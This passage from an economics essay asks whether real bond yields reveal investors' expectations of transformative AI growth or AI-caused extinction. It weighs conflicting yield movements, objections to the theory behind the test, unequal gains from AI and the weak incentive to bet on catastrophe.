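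In a similar episode three weeks earlier, yields had fallen instead. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni 2026) describes a day in mid-October when the 30-year yield fell by 0.10 points and the 10-year by 0.09, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. Two opposite results don't settle the question. Yields also move a good deal for no clear reason. The 10-year real yield rose by 0.29 points between 6 and 16 November, about as much as a new 3 percent chance of transformation within ten years would justify, so small changes in investors' beliefs about AI couldn't be detected in yields.

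### Can bond prices reveal beliefs about AI?

The theory behind the test assumes that people value an extra dollar less as economic growth makes them richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". If AI only made existing goods cheaper, a rich person might have little use for another dollar. But if it produced something new and expensive, such as a treatment that reversed ageing, people would want as much money as possible when it went on sale, so they would save more now, which would push interest rates down.

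The gains could also go to a minority. A worker who expects AI to enrich shareholders and eliminate her job has good reason to save, and if enough people think like her, expected growth could lower interest rates. In Chow and colleagues' simple case, everyone shares in the boom, but the economists in the Karger survey expect the richest tenth of American households to own 80 percent of wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, up from 71 percent in 2023.

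The extinction half of the argument is weaker than the growth half. It requires people who fear a catastrophe to borrow and spend, but many would behave as usual because they think their plans matter only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. An investor who is sure of disaster also gains little by betting on it, since she can sell bonds and enjoy the money for a few years but gets no payout for being right.

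Investors who expect an AI boom can bet on it more directly by buying shares in AI companies than by trading bonds. They push bond yields up only if they move money out of bonds or borrow to buy the shares. Real yields are therefore evidence that large investors as a group don't expect an imminent transformation, but weaker evidence that no well-informed minority expects one.
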